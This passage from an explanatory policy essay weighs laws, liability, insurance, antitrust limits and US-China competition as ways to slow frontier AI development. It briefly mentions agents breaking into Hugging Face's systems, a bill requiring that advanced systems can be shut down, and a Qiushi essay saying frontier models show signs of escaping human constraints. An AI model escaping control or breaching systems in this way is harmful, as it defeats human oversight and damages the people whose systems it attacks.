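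New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks but give companies only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the smallest subject to the main duties. In the two-company example, the fine would barely reduce the $2 billion gain from cutting safety work. Bad publicity and court orders may matter more.

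Illinois goes further on checking with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law makes the accord's third layer compulsory. An annual audit could still miss a dangerous model that a company trained and released between audits.

None of these laws sets a maximum risk or a maximum speed. They mostly force companies to disclose what they are doing, which helps customers, courts and voters put pressure on them. Two federal bills would do more. 鲍 described one of them, the bipartisan "AI Kill Switch Act", in *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够* ("Jensen Huang: AI safety needs no new laws, market forces are enough"). It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a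 shutdown if a system showed signs of running out of control with catastrophic results. The other bill, from Sanders and others, would stop work on superintelligence until federal safety rules were ready. It is the only one of these measures that mainly restricts pace.

### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits work best when the victim and the culprit are easy to identify. Hugging Face knows whose agents broke into its systems and can calculate what the repairs cost, but a hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never find out whether the criminals used AI, let alone which model. Courts also act after the harm, so how much they influence a developer beforehand depends on how seriously it takes the risk of a judgment.

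Compulsory insurance could make developers pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. Suppose a developer must insure against $100 billion of damage, and the insurer puts the chance of a claim that large at 1 percent a year. The premium will be at least $1 billion a year. If better safeguards halve the chance, the developer saves about $500 million a year, even if no disaster ever happens. An insurer can also inspect the company, charge more for risky behaviour, or refuse to cover an untested model. If the law forbids operating without cover, the developer could not legally run that model.

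Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else will pay. Trout calls it a net regulatory effect when the insurer's precautions outweigh this carelessness. In practice, some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but others have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged companies to treat safety as a formality and hide information.

For frontier AI, Trout recommends a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophic risks. A specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly, would cover the few largest companies. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, since they would share the losses. The law would forbid a developer from simply insuring itself through its own subsidiary. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not pay for the research.)

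This plan requires estimating the chance of a disaster, and nobody can do that reliably for loss of control. Insurers sometimes cover risks with little history, but they charge a lot and limit what they will pay. No policy could cover the worst outcomes, because there might be no survivors to compensate.

The measures differ in what they demand and in how they might affect speed:

| Measure | What it requires | How it could slow a company |
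|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Controls, outside checks and board oversight | Only if the company chooses to wait |
| SB 53 | A published framework, incident reports and whistleblower protection | If the company's own framework tells it to stop |
| RAISE Act | A published framework and faster incident reports | No fixed waiting period |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Little, since audits can run alongside development |
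| Liability | Payment for harm that a court attributes to the company | If waiting costs less than the expected damages |
| Compulsory insurance | Enough cover for a catastrophe | If the insurer raises its price or refuses cover |

### Is it legal to slow down together?

If the main problem is that no company wants to slow down alone, the obvious solution is for companies to agree to slow down together, though this could draw scrutiny under American antitrust law because competitors would be agreeing to offer less.

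On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported their claim that the leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement. According to TechSpot, the subscribers consider the plan self-serving and say it is meant to limit competition. The investor Michael Burry had made a similar point that week, writing that competitors were catching up quickly and that a slowdown would favour the companies already ahead.

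A company may slow down on its own for any reason. The subscribers therefore have to show that the companies agreed to act together, and several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement. Private talks could be stronger evidence. 虎嗅网's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026) ("Three AI giants' CEOs debate on one stage") reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting for weeks and had discussed a permanent safety body. But talking about safety standards is different from agreeing to delay products, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models that autumn.

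If the companies did agree, a good motive might not protect them from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. Companies have more freedom to write technical safety standards together, and Gan notes that the Justice Department judges such projects by their effects. He says the regular meetings the accord calls for may also raise antitrust concerns.

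Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. Both can be right, because a company can test and monitor its own models without anyone's permission but can't legally bind its competitors to a slower pace. In November, most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

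The legal risk makes it harder for the industry to solve the problem by itself. Zuckerberg's approach, in which each company decides alone, carries the least legal risk, but it can't remove the advantage of being first. A law that sets the same limit for everyone could remove that advantage, and companies would not be conspiring by obeying it.

### Would caution hand the lead to China?

A rule that binds every American company does not bind Chinese ones, so critics argue that the United States would give up its lead for nothing. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) counters that giving up safety rules to win the race makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules slow innovation, and a faster country ends up more secure.

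Abiri doubts that any lead lasts, because AI techniques spread quickly. Abiri's evidence includes Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which found that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. That figure is now old, and a gap in test scores doesn't show how many months it would take to close. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. The American companies also had stronger unreleased models, so a comparison of products may understate their lead.

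China is ahead in some areas. When Amazon released Ergo in December as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

A short American lead over China can be used to argue for or against slowing down. Abiri concludes that giving up lasting safety for an advantage that will disappear within months is foolish. A critic can answer that even a modest delay could lose a lead of only a few months. How much the lead would shrink depends partly on how far Chinese developers rely on American discoveries. Suppose the lead is six months and every American company is delayed by three. If China's progress is independent, the lead falls to three months. If Chinese developers are also delayed by a month and a half, because they have less to copy, it falls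 only to four and a half months.

Abiri argues that clear rules attract investment and credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. That overstates the standards' role, since both companies also benefited from subsidies and cheaper batteries. A better argument that rules need not slow innovation is that many safety duties take little time. An incident report or an audit that runs alongside development would hardly affect the race with China, though a waiting period before training the next model might.

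The claim about security is the hardest to judge. Abiri thinks that careless racing would spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and tempt countries to build systems they can't control. Winning the race wouldn't protect the United States from an American system that escaped. But a lead could also help with safety, because a country that is a year ahead can use some of that year for tests. The critics are right that losing the lead would be harmful if China would use it recklessly, but they can't simply assume that it would.

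Since 2023, China has required companies to assess and register many chatbots before offering them to the public, though these rules deal largely with what the chatbots may say. According to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), the country's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life.

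The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), said the essay contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

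China has not offered to slow down, and an essay does not commit it to doing so. Its leaders want rapid adoption of AI, and its companies compete with one another and with American companies. But the warnings make it less plausible that China would reject every agreement on principle. American negotiators could test this by proposing a limit that both countries can check, such as a cap on the computing power used in the largest training runs, before assuming that the United States would be alone in accepting limits.
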